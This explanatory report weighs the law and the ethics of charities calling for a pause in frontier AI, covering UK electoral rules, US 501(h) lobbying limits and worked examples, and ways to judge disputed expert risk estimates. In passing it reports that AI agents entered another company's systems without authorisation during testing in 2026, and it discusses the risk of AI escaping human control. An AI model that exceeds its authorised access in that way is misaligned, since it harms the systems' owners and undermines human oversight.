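- **£10,000 across the UK.** Above this, a charity must register with the Electoral Commission. OSCR's *When does electoral law apply to charities?* (2025), from the Scottish charity regulator, makes clear that staff costs count.
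- **£20,000 in England, or £10,000 in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland.** Above these, a registered campaigner must record its spending and donations, as Civil Society's *Government publishes guidance on non-party campaigning* explains.
- **About £587,000 in England.** This is the most that a fully registered campaigner may spend there, according to Bates Wells' *New spending limits for non-party campaigners*, with lower limits in the other nations.

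A charity that expects to spend more than £10,000 should register early. Once an election has been called, the charity cannot spend above that sum until the Electoral Commission confirms its registration, as the two regulators' chairs pointed out in a joint blog article (Charity Commission, 2023).

The Representation of the People Bill, which would change some election rules, passed the Commons in September 2026, and BOVF's *Overseas voting debated in the House of Lords* (2026) shows that it was still in committee in the Lords on 24 November. The change most likely to affect a small charity, described in the UK government's *Imprints* (2026), would require organisations below the registration threshold to include an imprint naming who is behind the material in their unpaid online election campaigning. Ministers have separately asked the Electoral Commission to review spending limits, but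 the part of their letter quoted in Unlock Democracy's *Democracy campaigners warn of missed opportunities* concerns parties and candidates.

### United States: elections and lobbying

The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) confirms that tax law prohibits section 501(c)(3) organisations, which include public charities, from political campaign activity. A charity therefore cannot endorse a candidate for supporting a pause, or urge voters to reject one for opposing it.

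A US charity may lobby, which in tax law means trying to influence legislation, but only within limits. Unless the charity opts for a different test, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of its activities. The IRS, the federal tax agency, sets no percentage and considers all the circumstances, including money and the time of staff and volunteers. A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its tax exemption and face a tax of 5 per cent of its lobbying spending. Managers may owe the same percentage if they approved the spending knowing the charity would probably lose its exemption as a result.

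Most charities can replace this vague test with a fixed budget by filing a one-page form. Lawyers call this the 501(h) election, although it has nothing to do with voting. Churches and private foundations cannot use it. The budget depends on what the charity spends on its exempt purposes each year, and IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out the scale. A charity that spends $2 million would calculate its limit like this:

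| Part of annual spending | Share it may spend on lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Last $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| **Total: $2 million** | | **$250,000** |

Of that $250,000, no more than a quarter ($62,500) may go on "grass roots" lobbying, which means appeals to the public about legislation. Political Law Briefing (2026) confirms the 25 per cent limit. The overall limit cannot exceed $1 million for a charity of any size.

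A charity that goes over its limit pays a tax of 25 per cent on the excess. If the charity above spent $290,000 on direct lobbying, it would owe $10,000. It would lose its exemption only if it overspent heavily across four years, normally by more than half of its total allowance for that period. In an official example on FindLaw, an organisation with a four-year allowance of $355,000 spends $420,000. It owes tax for the years in which it overspent, but keeps its exemption because its total spending is below the $532,500 threshold.

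The 501(h) spending limit suits charities that depend on volunteers. Their unpaid time counts under the "substantial part" test but not toward the 501(h) limit, although the charity must count what it spends recruiting and training them to lobby.

### Which American pause statements count as lobbying

The federal regulation *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* (eCFR) defines both kinds of lobbying for charities that have made the 501(h) election. Direct lobbying is a communication to a legislator, or to an official who helps to shape legislation, that refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. Grass roots lobbying is a communication to the public that does the same and also encourages people to act, for example by asking them to contact a legislator or by naming members of Congress who are undecided.

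| What the charity does | Does it count as lobbying? |
|---|---|
| Asks a senator to support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, direct lobbying |
| Asks its supporters to tell their representatives to vote for the bill | Yes, grass roots lobbying |
| Praises the bill in its newsletter without encouraging readers to act | No |
| Asks supporters to write to Congress for a specific law that nobody has introduced | Yes, grass roots lobbying |
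| Asks OpenAI and Anthropic to stop training larger models | No, because it isn't trying to influence legislation |
| Asks a court to order the companies to stop, as four nonprofits did in November | No, because a court is not a legislative body |

General slogans usually do not count as lobbying. In one of the regulation's examples, a charity gives people a coupon to send to their legislators with the words "I support a drug-free America". This is not lobbying, because the phrase does not refer to a particular bill. In another example, the charity urges support for the "President's plan for a drug-free America", which is lobbying because the public already connects that phrase with a bill in Congress. "Keep humans in control of AI" is probably still a general slogan. "Ban superintelligence" was one too until September 2026, but a bill now has almost that name, so a charity that asks supporters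 to send those words to Congress should count the expense as lobbying.

Under the rule on eCFR, a treaty that the president must submit to the Senate becomes "legislation" when his representative begins to negotiate its terms with other countries. The US government is not known to be negotiating a treaty to pause AI development, so a charity can presumably call for one now without this counting as lobbying. If talks began, asking a senator for such a treaty would count. Asking Congress to pass a resolution in favour of one would count already, because the rule covers resolutions as well as bills.

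It is unclear whether the joint statement of September 2026 would count as lobbying. Its supporters name no American bill and address governments in general. But they describe a moratorium and five conditions for ending it, which an official might regard as a specific proposal for legislation. A cautious charity that sent the text to Congress would record the cost as lobbying. For one signature, that would be the cost of a few hours of staff time.

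A charity may publish a report that concludes in favour of a pending bill without counting it as lobbying, as long as the report sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own view and does not directly ask them to contact legislators. But if the charity published the report mainly for lobbying and then posted it to 10,000 supporters with a request to write to Congress, it might have to count what it had spent on the report in the previous six months as lobbying.

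### Scotland, Canada, Australia and New Zealand

Scottish charities have their own regulator, OSCR, but follow much the same principles as English ones. They may campaign if this advances their purposes, and UK electoral law applies to them too. OSCR's *Charities and campaigning on political issues guidance* says that when charities campaign jointly, the activity must be consistent with each charity's purposes. A charity working with a non-charity must also make sure the partner's political connections do not compromise the charity's independence.

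Canada used to limit most charities to spending about 10 per cent of their resources on political activities. In 2018 an Ontario court struck down the restriction in a case brought by the charity Canada Without Poverty, and Parliament then changed the law. Canadian charities may now do as much public policy work as they like, including calling for a pause in generative AI development, if it furthers their charitable purposes. They may not support or oppose a party or candidate.

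Australian judges have moved further from *Bowman*. In *Aid/Watch v Commissioner of Taxation* (2010), the High Court considered a group that campaigned to make foreign aid more effective. The majority held that lawfully generating public debate about the relief of poverty was itself of public benefit, and that Australian law has no general rule against political objects. This avoided Lord Parker's difficulty, because judges could treat debate as valuable without deciding which side was right. Since 2013, Australian legislation has recognised promoting or opposing a change in law or policy as a charitable purpose where it furthers another charitable purpose.

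New Zealand's Supreme Court also rejected a blanket rule that political purposes cannot be charitable, in a 2014 case about Greenpeace. But the majority warned that an organisation promoting a particular view would often struggle to show that its success would benefit the public. Greenpeace had to return to court and did not win the right to register until 2020. A group formed mainly to seek an AI pause would therefore have a better chance of becoming a charity in Australia or New Zealand than in England, but it could still be refused.

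### What regulators have said about AI

Charity regulators have so far discussed AI mostly as something that charities use. The Charity Commission's *Charities and Artificial Intelligence* (April 2024) advised trustees to keep people in charge of important decisions and to check what AI tools produce, but did not discuss campaigning about AI development. The Commission did not expect to issue specific guidance on using AI and preferred trustees to apply its existing guidance. A 2026 legal commentary on Mondaq found that the Commission still had no plans for formal guidance.

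Regulators from nine nations met in Ireland in October 2026, a few weeks after the joint statement. According to the Charity Commission's *Joint communique from International Charity Regulator leaders* (2026), they agreed to set up a working group on digital transformation and AI. They recorded no view on whether charities should take positions on a pause. Some regulators reported a rise in campaign-style complaints written entirely by AI, and a charity that takes a controversial position on AI might well attract such complaints. The Charity Commission has promised to assess every concern it receives, but to resist complaints that "weaponise the legitimate work of charities".

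A board that asks for a pause will therefore have to rely on the general rules, which leave the choice to the trustees. In CC9 the Charity Commission tells trustees that they do not have to campaign and should not feel under outside pressure to do so. The same rules would let one charity call for a pause and another oppose it, so trustees cannot treat the lawfulness of a position as evidence that it is right.

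## Whether speaking serves the people a charity exists for

A charity can be legally free to support a pause in AI development and still be unwise to do so. Its trustees have to judge whether a pause would be good for the people they serve and, separately, whether their charity should speak about it. A housing charity might be convinced that frontier AI is dangerous but have nothing to add to what computer scientists have already told ministers. A charity for blind people might think a pause unwise and still need to speak, because the people drafting the pause proposal have not considered that the charity's members use AI to read their letters.

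### Whether a pause would help them

One argument for a pause draws on charities' experience that the people they serve tend to suffer first when a new technology does harm. In Amnesty International's *Global*, an opinion piece from June 2023, Eliza Campbell and Michael Kleinman gave the example of early versions of ChatGPT suggesting that Indigenous women were worth less than other people. Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, made a similar case in an open letter to governments and AI companies in September 2026. The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* reported his concern that automating essential services can leave marginalised people further behind. He also warned that failures of AI agents could cut whole populations off from drinking water, heating and banking, according to Newsbeast's *ΟΗΕ*, a Greek news report. A week without heating could kill a frail person who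 lives alone, though most people would find it only unpleasant.

Much of this harm, however, comes from systems already in use. Council software that wrongly refuses benefit claims would keep refusing them if OpenAI stopped training its next model. More capable models could plausibly make fraud and attacks on water companies worse, so a pause might protect people from those. It would do little about a badly designed benefits system, where the fault lies in the decision to automate. Before counting a harm in favour of a pause, a board should ask whether the next generation of models would make it worse.

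Some harms could not be undone. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt cited a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that the worst case could be a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" over advanced AI. Governments can lift a pause, having lost some time, if the danger turns out to be small, but they may not get another chance to pause if they carry on and the danger is real. This should matter a great deal to charities concerned with the decades ahead, such as those for children.

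But a pause can also do irreversible harm, for example if a patient dies waiting for a treatment it delayed. The passage Hunt quotes describes a worst case but gives no probability for it. The argument is most persuasive for capabilities that could end human control altogether, such as recursive self-improvement, and less persuasive as a reason to stop work on every large model.

The signatories of the September 2026 joint statement, published by Media Rights Agenda, also rely on AI developers' acceptance of the need to slow down, calling it "a significant admission". People seldom volunteer that their own product is dangerous, so outsiders have reason to listen when they do.

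It is less clear that the admission harms the companies. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position could benefit the leader. According to Newsbeast, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Dario Amodei of Anthropic of trying to preserve America's lead, and pointed to his proposals for tighter export controls. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is easier to believe. Hunt reports that he said in Davos early in 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed, which is what someone afraid to stop alone would likely say.

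Even a sincere admission supports only the claim that the danger is serious. Campbell and Kleinman were responding to an earlier admission, in which more than 350 AI professionals, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, warned of extinction. They concluded that these companies had the power to prevent harm and should start checking their products for it, but they did not ask for a halt.

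The main argument against a pause is that it would delay benefits to the same people. BCS, Britain's professional body for computing and itself a registered charity, argued in 2023 that a pause would delay research on disease, climate change and hunger. Casovan and Shankar made the same point in *Generative AI Needs Guardrails, Not a Pause* about AI that predicts protein shapes and suggests new drugs. They wrote it for the Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems. Despite his warnings, Türk accepts that billions of people already benefit from AI, including through scientific discovery and access to information across languages.

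Some of these benefits reach people through charities. Civil Society's *An AI policy ‘nobody has read is not governance’, charities warned* (2026) reported that Andrew Harper of Epworth Investment Management, a Christian fund manager, told a charity audience in September 2026 that a small charity can now write decent funding bids and produce materials in 11 languages. A refugee who reads only Tigrinya may not get help without a leaflet in her own language.

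How much a pause would delay depends on which AI work it stops. BCS argued against pausing all AI research, but the letter it was answering concerned only the most powerful models. BCS also observed that most of the AI then having an impact was narrow, meaning it did one kind of job. If a pause covered only the most powerful models, a hospital could keep developing a system that only reads scans, and the small charity could keep translating its leaflets with the model it already has.

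Beneficiaries would lose more under stricter proposals. Under the House bill, a medical charity could not adapt a covered model for its patients, and the joint statement's proposal could keep frontier models off the market for many years. Trustees who support a pause should be able to tell their beneficiaries which benefits it would delay.

BCS's other main objection was that a pause would be "asymmetric", because criminals, companies and whole countries might ignore it and gain an advantage. Casovan and Shankar expected research to continue in secret, and thought government oversight of AI too undeveloped to prevent it. If they are right, careless developers would catch up with the careful ones who paused, and the people a charity serves would be no safer. This is a strong objection to a pause by one company or one country.

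Hunt, who wants an international moratorium, replies that countries racing to develop AI endanger themselves. A government that builds AI into its weapons could lose control of them, which no country wants, and states have reached agreements on contentious issues before. States do share an interest in keeping control of their weapons, but they still fail to cooperate when each doubts that the others will keep their word. *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity?*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, describes a joint government ban on uncontrolled AI development in specific areas as something many consider unlikely. The objection to a global moratorium is therefore mostly about whether it will happen. A board could accept the objection in full and still believe that a moratorium would be good if states kept to it.

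### Three answers from 2023

BCS, the Responsible AI Institute and Amnesty's two writers all thought AI needed stronger controls, but none of them called for a halt in 2023. BCS proposed independent audits, health warnings and informed consent for users, and more use of "sandboxes", in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Casovan and Shankar, of the Responsible AI Institute, agreed with the pause letter about outside audits and shared safety protocols, but wanted lawmakers to act against particular harmful uses. They praised a British proposal to ban sexual deepfakes of people who had not consented.

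Campbell and Kleinman asked companies to carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for harm their products cause or might cause, disclosing it, and putting it right where they can. They also wanted companies to involve marginalised communities in designing products. They asked human rights organisations to build a deep understanding of generative AI and take the lead in identifying its harms.

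All three recommended something close to their own work. BCS, which promotes professional registration, suggested that registered professionals should develop AI. The Responsible AI Institute was building a scheme for assessing AI systems. Human rights organisations had helped develop the due diligence framework. The advice may still have been good, since organisations know most about the tools they use. But trustees should notice when the response to AI they prefer is more of the work their charity already does.

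Parts of these positions have aged badly. BCS considered it "somewhat misleading" to suggest that AI would become too powerful within six months or even six years. The six months passed without incident, but little more than three years later OpenAI's agents entered another company's systems without authorisation, which makes the longer forecast look complacent. BCS was right to doubt that governments would unite behind a pause, but the independent audits it wanted instead in 2023 have also been slow to arrive. In December 2026 the White House was still setting developers a deadline to hire auditors.

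BCS and the Responsible AI Institute wrote their papers before the incidents of 2026, in response to a proposed six-month pause. A campaigner who quotes the papers as opposition to today's moratorium proposals is misusing them. A board that wants either organisation's current view should ask for it.

Amnesty has since called for a halt to one use of AI, in warfare. Neither that call nor its support for child safety measures commits it to supporting a moratorium on frontier models.

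Campbell and Kleinman wanted companies to carry out due diligence while developing AI, whereas the signatories of the joint statement want a moratorium on development, on human rights grounds, until the law makes due diligence compulsory. They no longer trust voluntary commitments because, they say, companies return to accelerated development after each warning. They also complain that the rules for AI remain far weaker than those for medicines and aviation.

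The comparison with medicines supports only part of what they ask. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe before selling it, but regulators let the company continue its research in the meantime. The comparison therefore supports requiring approval before companies release a model, but a halt in training needs a further justification, such as the danger that a model does damage before release. The intrusions disclosed in the summer of 2026 are some evidence of that danger, because they happened during testing.

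### Whether this charity should say so

Supporters of speaking up often begin with who has access to government. Mason's *The AI dilemma*, a November 2026 column in the charity press, cited a Spotlight on Corruption report that found the UK government met the tech industry 137 times while developing its AI policy and never met environmental groups. *Grassroots and non-profit perspectives on generative AI*, research for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, an anti-poverty charity, found that nonprofits, especially grassroots ones, had too small a part in discussions and decisions about AI.

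Türk sees the same imbalance internationally. He told the UN Human Rights Council that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over AI, and that delay in governing it only helps the large technology companies, their owners and those who enable them (Euronews, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity*, 2026). In a letter a week later, he lamented that the world relies almost entirely on a few companies to make the right choices for everyone (quoted in The Straits Times, *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*).

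Unequal access is a good reason for a charity to ask for a meeting with the minister, but it doesn't settle what the charity should say. The charity could ask for a pause, oppose one, or talk about benefit claims. The government lacks evidence from the people charities work with, and a charity can supply it whatever its view of frontier AI.

Some also argue that if charities stay silent, others will set the terms. Zoe Amar, a digital expert, told a conference of charitable foundations in November 2026 that civil society does not know where it wants to stand on AI, and asked how it could use its influence for good without knowing this. She described charities as an early warning system for AI's effects on communities (Civil Society, *Sector must decide where on ‘AI spectrum’ it wants to be*, 2026). Charity Digital's *Is it a risk not to use AI?* likewise argues that charities that engage now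 will help shape AI and the rules for it.

The terms of a pause can matter a great deal to the people a charity serves. If Parliament legislated for one, somebody would have to decide whether it covered the transcription software that a deaf employee relies on, and charities that had kept out of the debate might hear about that decision too late. But a charity can take part without choosing a side. In 2023 Connected by Data assembled 11 people as a People's Panel on AI to engage with the British government's AI Safety Summit. Many of the panel's recommendations were about involving the public in how AI is developed and governed, according to Charity Digital's *Can technological change be stopped?* A charity could help its beneficiaries take part in a similar panel, whether or not it supports a pause.

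Critics of speaking can argue that frontier AI has too little to do with the charity's purpose. The Charity Commission made a legal objection of this kind to the youth charity that paid for an anti-war advertisement. A practical objection is that the charity may add nothing to the statement except its name. A hospice has earned public trust by caring for dying people. If it signs without any particular knowledge of AI, it uses that trust to support a claim it can judge no better than its supporters can.

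Campaigners might reply that they need the charity's name, because politicians are used to technologists disagreeing with each other and may take more notice when hospices and youth clubs are worried too. This argument has some merit, but it depends on politicians believing that each organisation has thought about the matter for itself. A minister who asks a hospice's chief executive why she signed, and hears only the campaign's talking points, will discount the other signatories as well.

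Others fear that talk of extinction distracts from harm happening now. *10 reasons nonprofits, charities and purpose-led organisations shouldn't use Large Language Models*, published by the digital agency Torchbox in April 2023, argued that fear of an all-powerful AI obscures the damage that existing models do through bias, discrimination and false information. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives* takes a similar view and adds that talk of "existential risk" mirrors the technology industry's own story about itself. A charity that gets one meeting a year with a minister and spends it on superintelligence may have no time to raise the case of a family whose benefits a computer stopped by mistake.

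Campaigners have since tried to avoid this choice. Türk wrote about discrimination and existential risk in the same letter, and the joint statement's signatories mention a threat to humanity alongside mass fraud and the loss of entry-level jobs. Journalists may still report only one kind of harm. But the larger danger could be real even if discussing it is a distraction, and a charity that believes it is real has a reason to mention it. A charity can sensibly decide by considering what other work it would have to drop. It could still take the family's case to the minister if supporting a pause took an afternoon, but perhaps not if it took up the policy officer's whole spring.

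Many charities would do better with a narrower demand than a halt or slowdown. *A roadmap for action*, by the American research organisation AI Now Institute, urges advocates to concentrate on policy issues rooted in people's lives. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 includes several such demands, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The declaration's supporters want companies to test products before release for risks such as increased suicidal thoughts, to label what AI produces, and to give people the power to shut down powerful systems immediately. The only halt they want is to the race towards superintelligence. A mental health charity could draw on its own knowledge to support the testing demand, and could later tell whether companies had complied.

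Even narrow demands can be hard to win, though. APC's *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, issued with civil society groups in June 2026, concentrates on a single use of AI, but armed forces have strong reasons to resist it. And people who think that AI could escape human control will object that a charity might win every narrow demand it makes and leave the main danger untouched. *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*, an opinion piece published by the Business and Human Rights Centre the day after the joint statement, expresses this view without compromise in its title. Trustees who agree with it should not settle for labels on chatbots. Those who are unsure can press for testing now and still support a halt later.

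### Charities that use the tools they would halt

About four in five British charities now routinely use AI, according to Civil Society's *Trust issues rise as charities’ AI adoption continues* (2026), so a charity that supports a pause may look hypocritical. Mason admits that although she is increasingly among those terrified by AI, she finds it too convenient to ignore, and she thanks ChatGPT for the cover of her own magazine.

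A charity can consistently use today's chatbot while asking companies not to train a more powerful one. Many drivers similarly support lower speed limits, and their experience on the road makes their views more worth hearing. The charity's position is harder to defend if it supports the joint statement, which also covers sales. Before supporting it, the charity should work out how it would manage without the tool, and if a helpline would close, it should reconsider what it is asking for.

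People who work in charities have said more in public about using AI than about pausing it. Torchbox's *Charity leadership and AI* describes a discussion in which charity leaders agreed that standing still was one of the biggest risks they faced. They meant their own organisations, so a leader could agree and still want OpenAI to slow down. Harper sees real benefits for small charities but warned that AI's "uncontrolled rise" would affect many charities' services. He would not let AI decide whom a charity turns away, because somebody must be answerable for it.

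Asking charity staff directly about a pause is more useful than inferring their views from surveys about AI in general. In a 2025 survey cited in Charity Digital's *What is conscious AI?*, 62 per cent of charities were excited about AI and 60 per cent were worried, so at least a fifth were both. A worried charity might want a pause, or it might want companies to fix AI's errors faster. In October 2026, Charity Digital came closer by asking people in the sector whether charities would benefit from a pause, but that still doesn't establish whether beneficiaries would. A pause could save a charity from having to keep up with new software but make its clients wait longer for better hearing aids.

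### A worked illustration

A simple formula can show how the judgement about a pause and the judgement about speaking fit together:

**net value = q(H − B) − C**

*q* is the chance that the charity's speaking out determines whether the pause happens, *H* is the harm the pause would avert, *B* is the benefit the pause would delay, and *C* is what speaking out costs the charity. The figures below are invented, and *C* is £8,000 throughout.

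| What the charity supports | q | H − B | q(H − B) | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A global pause that does more good than harm | 1 in 100,000 | +£2 billion | +£20,000 | **+£12,000** |
| A global pause that does more harm than good | 1 in 100,000 | −£2 billion | −£20,000 | **−£28,000** |
| A narrower demand that does more good than harm | 1 in 1,000 | +£20 million | +£20,000 | **+£12,000** |

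Trustees need to decide whether a pause is a good idea before they sign, even if they think one more signature can't do much damage. As the first two rows show, a small *q* shrinks the good a charity might do and the harm it might do by the same proportion. If its influence is too slight for the harm to matter, it is also too slight to justify spending £8,000. Even if speaking were free, the charity in the second row would still do £20,000 of expected harm.

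The narrower demand is worth as much as the good global pause. A hundred times less is at stake, but the charity is a hundred times more likely to make the difference. The board may also find the narrower demand easier to judge, because it can check an estimate of £20 million against its own casework, while an estimate of £2 billion for a global pause depends on forecasts about technology that specialists dispute.

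The table counts benefits to everyone, but a charity has to spend its money on its own purposes. If only 1 per cent of the £2 billion went to the people it serves, its expected contribution to them would fall to £200, and an £8,000 campaign would cost £7,800 more than that. Signing a letter after £150 of staff time would still produce a net benefit of £50, if the trustees were right about the pause.

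These quantities are hard to estimate, and nobody can measure *q* to within a factor of ten. Some people will also object to putting a price on lives. The formula leaves out other possible benefits of speaking, such as an invitation to later talks. It is more useful for finding out what trustees disagree about than for calculating an answer. One trustee may think the pause would be harmful, while another thinks it is an excellent idea but doubts that a donkey sanctuary's statement would influence anyone.

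Trustees will usually be unsure whether *H* is larger than *B*. If they think the global pause in the table is equally likely to do £2 billion of net good or £2 billion of net harm, the two possibilities cancel out and the charity loses the £8,000 it spends on speaking. To break even, they must be 70 per cent confident that the pause would do good. A 70 per cent chance of gaining £20,000 is worth £14,000, and subtracting £6,000 for the 30 per cent chance of losing £20,000 leaves £8,000, which equals the cost of speaking. On these figures, a board that leans only slightly towards a pause would do better to spend the money on something else.

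## How much a charity needs to know before it speaks

Few charity boards include anyone who has studied frontier AI, so few could defend being 70 per cent confident that a pause would do good. But calling for a pause involves several kinds of claim, and a charity may be well placed to make some of them but not others.

### What charities know about AI

The best-known evidence on charities' skills is the Charity Digital Skills Report, an annual UK survey by the consultants Zoe Amar and Nissa Ramsay. In 2026 they received a record 807 responses, 71 per cent of them from charities with incomes up to £1 million. Civil Society reported that 79 per cent of the charities routinely used AI, a third of boards had poor AI skills, and 46 per cent of charities had no trustee with digital skills. Only 12 per cent thought their board had a strong grasp of AI, according to ICAEW's *Bridging the gap*.

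Amar and Ramsay did not draw a random sample. Amar (2026), in *How is your charity really finding digital and AI right now?*, invited charities of any size to take part, and Charity Times' *Gap in AI use between large and small charities ‘has now closed’* mentioned a prize draw for five awards of £300. People keen on technology are probably more willing to spend twenty minutes answering questions about it. The results are consistent with this. Amar (2026), in *AI adoption among charities shows no sign of slowing down*, reported that 88 per cent of the first 240 or so charities to respond were using AI daily. The final figure was 79 per cent, so only about 75 per cent of the later respondents can have been using it.

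Larger charities are also over-represented. In the 2025 survey, 43 per cent of respondents had incomes above £500,000 (Amar and Ramsay, *Charity Digital Skills Report 2025*, 2025), compared with 13 per cent of charities in England and Wales (Withers, *Government publishes analysis report of charity annual returns for 2024*). Charities with incomes below £100,000 make up 61 per cent of charities (Charity Commission, *Small but mighty*, 2026), but only about a quarter of the 2025 sample. Amar thought the 2026 sample was closer to the sector's actual make-up (interview with Ballam, *The Charity Digital Skills Report 2026*).

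A self-selected survey can show that a problem is common among charities interested enough to answer, but not that a third of all British boards are poor at AI. The true share is probably higher, since boards that take no interest in technology are less likely to be in the sample. The share of boards rated poor at AI fell from 44 per cent in 2025 to 33 per cent in 2026, while the share of charities without a digital trustee rose from 40 to 46 per cent, but both changes may come from a difference in who answered. Only 15 per cent of the 2025 respondents were trustees, so most of the people rating the boards were staff.

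When the Charity Commission surveyed trustees in 2024, only 3 per cent said their charity used AI, as UK Fundraising's *Charity Commission releases new data on AI use in charities* (2024) reported. That year's Charity Digital Skills Report put the figure at 61 per cent. The Commission's survey covered 2,541 trustees, according to its *Research with Trustees 2024* (2024), so chance can't explain the gap. Many small charities have no staff and little use for AI, which probably accounts for some of it. But some trustees may not have known that their staff were using AI, which is how Charity Excellence's *AI Future Charity Report Part 1* (2026) interprets the 3 per cent. A board should find out whether its own charity uses AI before it says anything about AI in public.

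Even an excellent digital trustee might not be much help in judging a moratorium. Someone who can choose a donor database or write a chatbot policy may not know whether a larger model could escape human control. Other results from the 2026 survey are more relevant. Amar told Ballam that just 8 per cent of charities were advocating for safe and responsible AI development, 6 per cent were researching people's experiences of AI or its impacts, and 3 per cent offered support to people whom AI had harmed or might harm. So most charities have not yet collected the evidence that ministers can't get elsewhere.

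### Four kinds of knowledge

| Kind of knowledge | A claim that depends on it | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| How AI systems work | The next models could escape human control | AI researchers and a few specialist nonprofits |
| What AI does to the people the charity serves | Our clients are losing money to AI-assisted fraud | Charities that have asked their clients and kept records |
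| What policy can enforce | Inspectors could detect a secret training run | Lawyers, regulators and computing specialists, with help from charities that have seen rules fail |
| What the public should accept | This danger is not worth the benefits | Nobody has special authority, but the people affected have a strong claim to a say |

A short statement can depend on all four. Suppose a debt advice charity wrote:

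> Since March, 40 of our clients have lost money to callers who used AI to imitate a relative's voice. Specialists disagree about how much worse the next models would make this fraud. Our clients should not carry that risk while the specialists find out. We ask the government to stop the release of more capable voice models until banks can detect these calls.

The charity can support the first sentence from its own files. It can check the second by reading what specialists on each side have written, without deciding who is right. The third is a judgement about what is acceptable, which the trustees can make as well as anyone. The last is the weakest, because the charity may not know whether banks could ever detect such calls. If they couldn't, the halt would never end. The charity should ask someone who works on bank fraud before publishing the statement.

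A charity needs more technical knowledge to take a position on the joint statement of September 2026, because one of the statement's conditions for ending the moratorium concerns recursive self-improvement. A debt charity's case files contain nothing about whether AI could improve itself faster than people could contain it, so the charity would have to rely on someone else. Its experience of enforcement is more useful. An adviser who has watched illegal lenders ignore a ban for years will know to ask who would inspect the AI companies and what would happen to one that refused inspection.

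### Whether non-experts should stay silent

Critics can argue that a charity without technical knowledge should say nothing about frontier AI. When it signs a statement, readers assume that somebody there has checked the claims. If nobody has, the charity has misled them, even if the claims are true. Most people would be annoyed if a theatre company issued advice on vaccine doses after reading one letter from a doctor.

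A common reply is that the public should decide how much risk to accept. Engineers can estimate the chance that a dam will fail, but the families living below it have at least as good a claim to decide whether that chance is acceptable. AI researchers likewise have no special training in weighing an earlier cancer treatment against a small chance of disaster. If only experts could speak, they would make that choice for everyone, and many of them work for companies that profit from continued AI development.

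The critic can answer that the families' opinions don't affect how likely the dam is to fail. People who call for an immediate halt imply that the danger is likely enough, and close enough, to justify stopping now. If AI could not escape control for another fifty years, halting this year would delay useful products and add very little safety. The likelihood and timing of harm are factual questions, and good intentions don't help a charity answer them.

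How much trustees need to know about the risk depends on the level they would refuse to accept. They can set that level first, then see whether experts' estimates fall above or below it. Suppose they would support a pause if the chance of catastrophe within ten years were above 1 in 100, provided that the pause would reduce it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction above 10 per cent, while a sceptic might say 1 in 10,000. The trustees then have to decide which expert to believe. If their threshold were 1 in a million, both estimates would exceed it and the disagreement would not matter, but they should be ready to explain why they accept greater risks elsewhere.

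Facts and values are hard to separate in this debate. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that the evidence a scientist needs before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, a manufacturer needs to be more certain that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. An AI researcher who says "there isn't enough evidence for a pause" is therefore partly judging which mistake would be worse. A charity can challenge that judgement without disputing the researcher's measurements.

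### Choosing between experts who disagree

Non-experts can often accept what the experts agree on. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) that ordinary people can use the web to check whether climate scientists are qualified, honest and in agreement. A charity that ran the same check on the danger from frontier AI would find that qualified people disagree.

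The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes disagreement about how likely humans are to lose control of AI. It also sets out an "evidence dilemma" for governments: those that act early may impose measures that turn out to be useless, but those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected. The report does not recommend particular policies, so a charity can't cite it as an endorsement of a pause. It came out in February 2026, before AI companies disclosed that summer's intrusions, so boards should look at later evidence too.

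In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five things a layperson can examine when experts disagree: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree with each side, the experts' qualifications and standing, the interests that might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

A charity can't settle the dispute about AI by comparing the qualifications or interests of those involved. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on the methods behind today's systems, yet Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could cause human extinction and LeCun has dismissed the idea. AI companies want to sell their products, while campaign groups may raise more money when people are frightened.

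Track records are more useful, though nobody has a record of correctly predicting extinction. A board can check what an expert predicted three years ago about AI's abilities today. BCS's six-year forecast counts against it on that test, but campaigners who predicted disasters that never came should lose credibility too. Trustees who can't follow the technical details can also notice whether an expert answers objections or only repeats the original claim.

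These checks fail if trustees choose an expert whose conclusion they already know. They will probably pick someone who agrees with them and then feel that they have taken advice. They could instead agree on two or three specialists in advance, including at least one known to disagree with the others, and ask each what evidence would change their mind. If the board still can't tell who is right, it can truthfully say that experts disagree and explain how much risk it would accept while they do.

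### What sixty signatures are worth

The number of signatories to a statement should reassure a charity's board more if they investigated the issue separately. The September joint statement had 60 or more signatories, but if one organisation investigated and the others trusted it, the board has only one investigation to rely on.

Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, written ρ (rho). It is 0 when errors in one judgement are unrelated to errors in another, and 1 when all the judgements are wrong in exactly the same way. Averaging *n* independent judgements of equal quality divides their variance, a measure of how far they tend to scatter, by *n*. If every pair has correlation ρ, the average is only as reliable as this number of independent judgements:

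**n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

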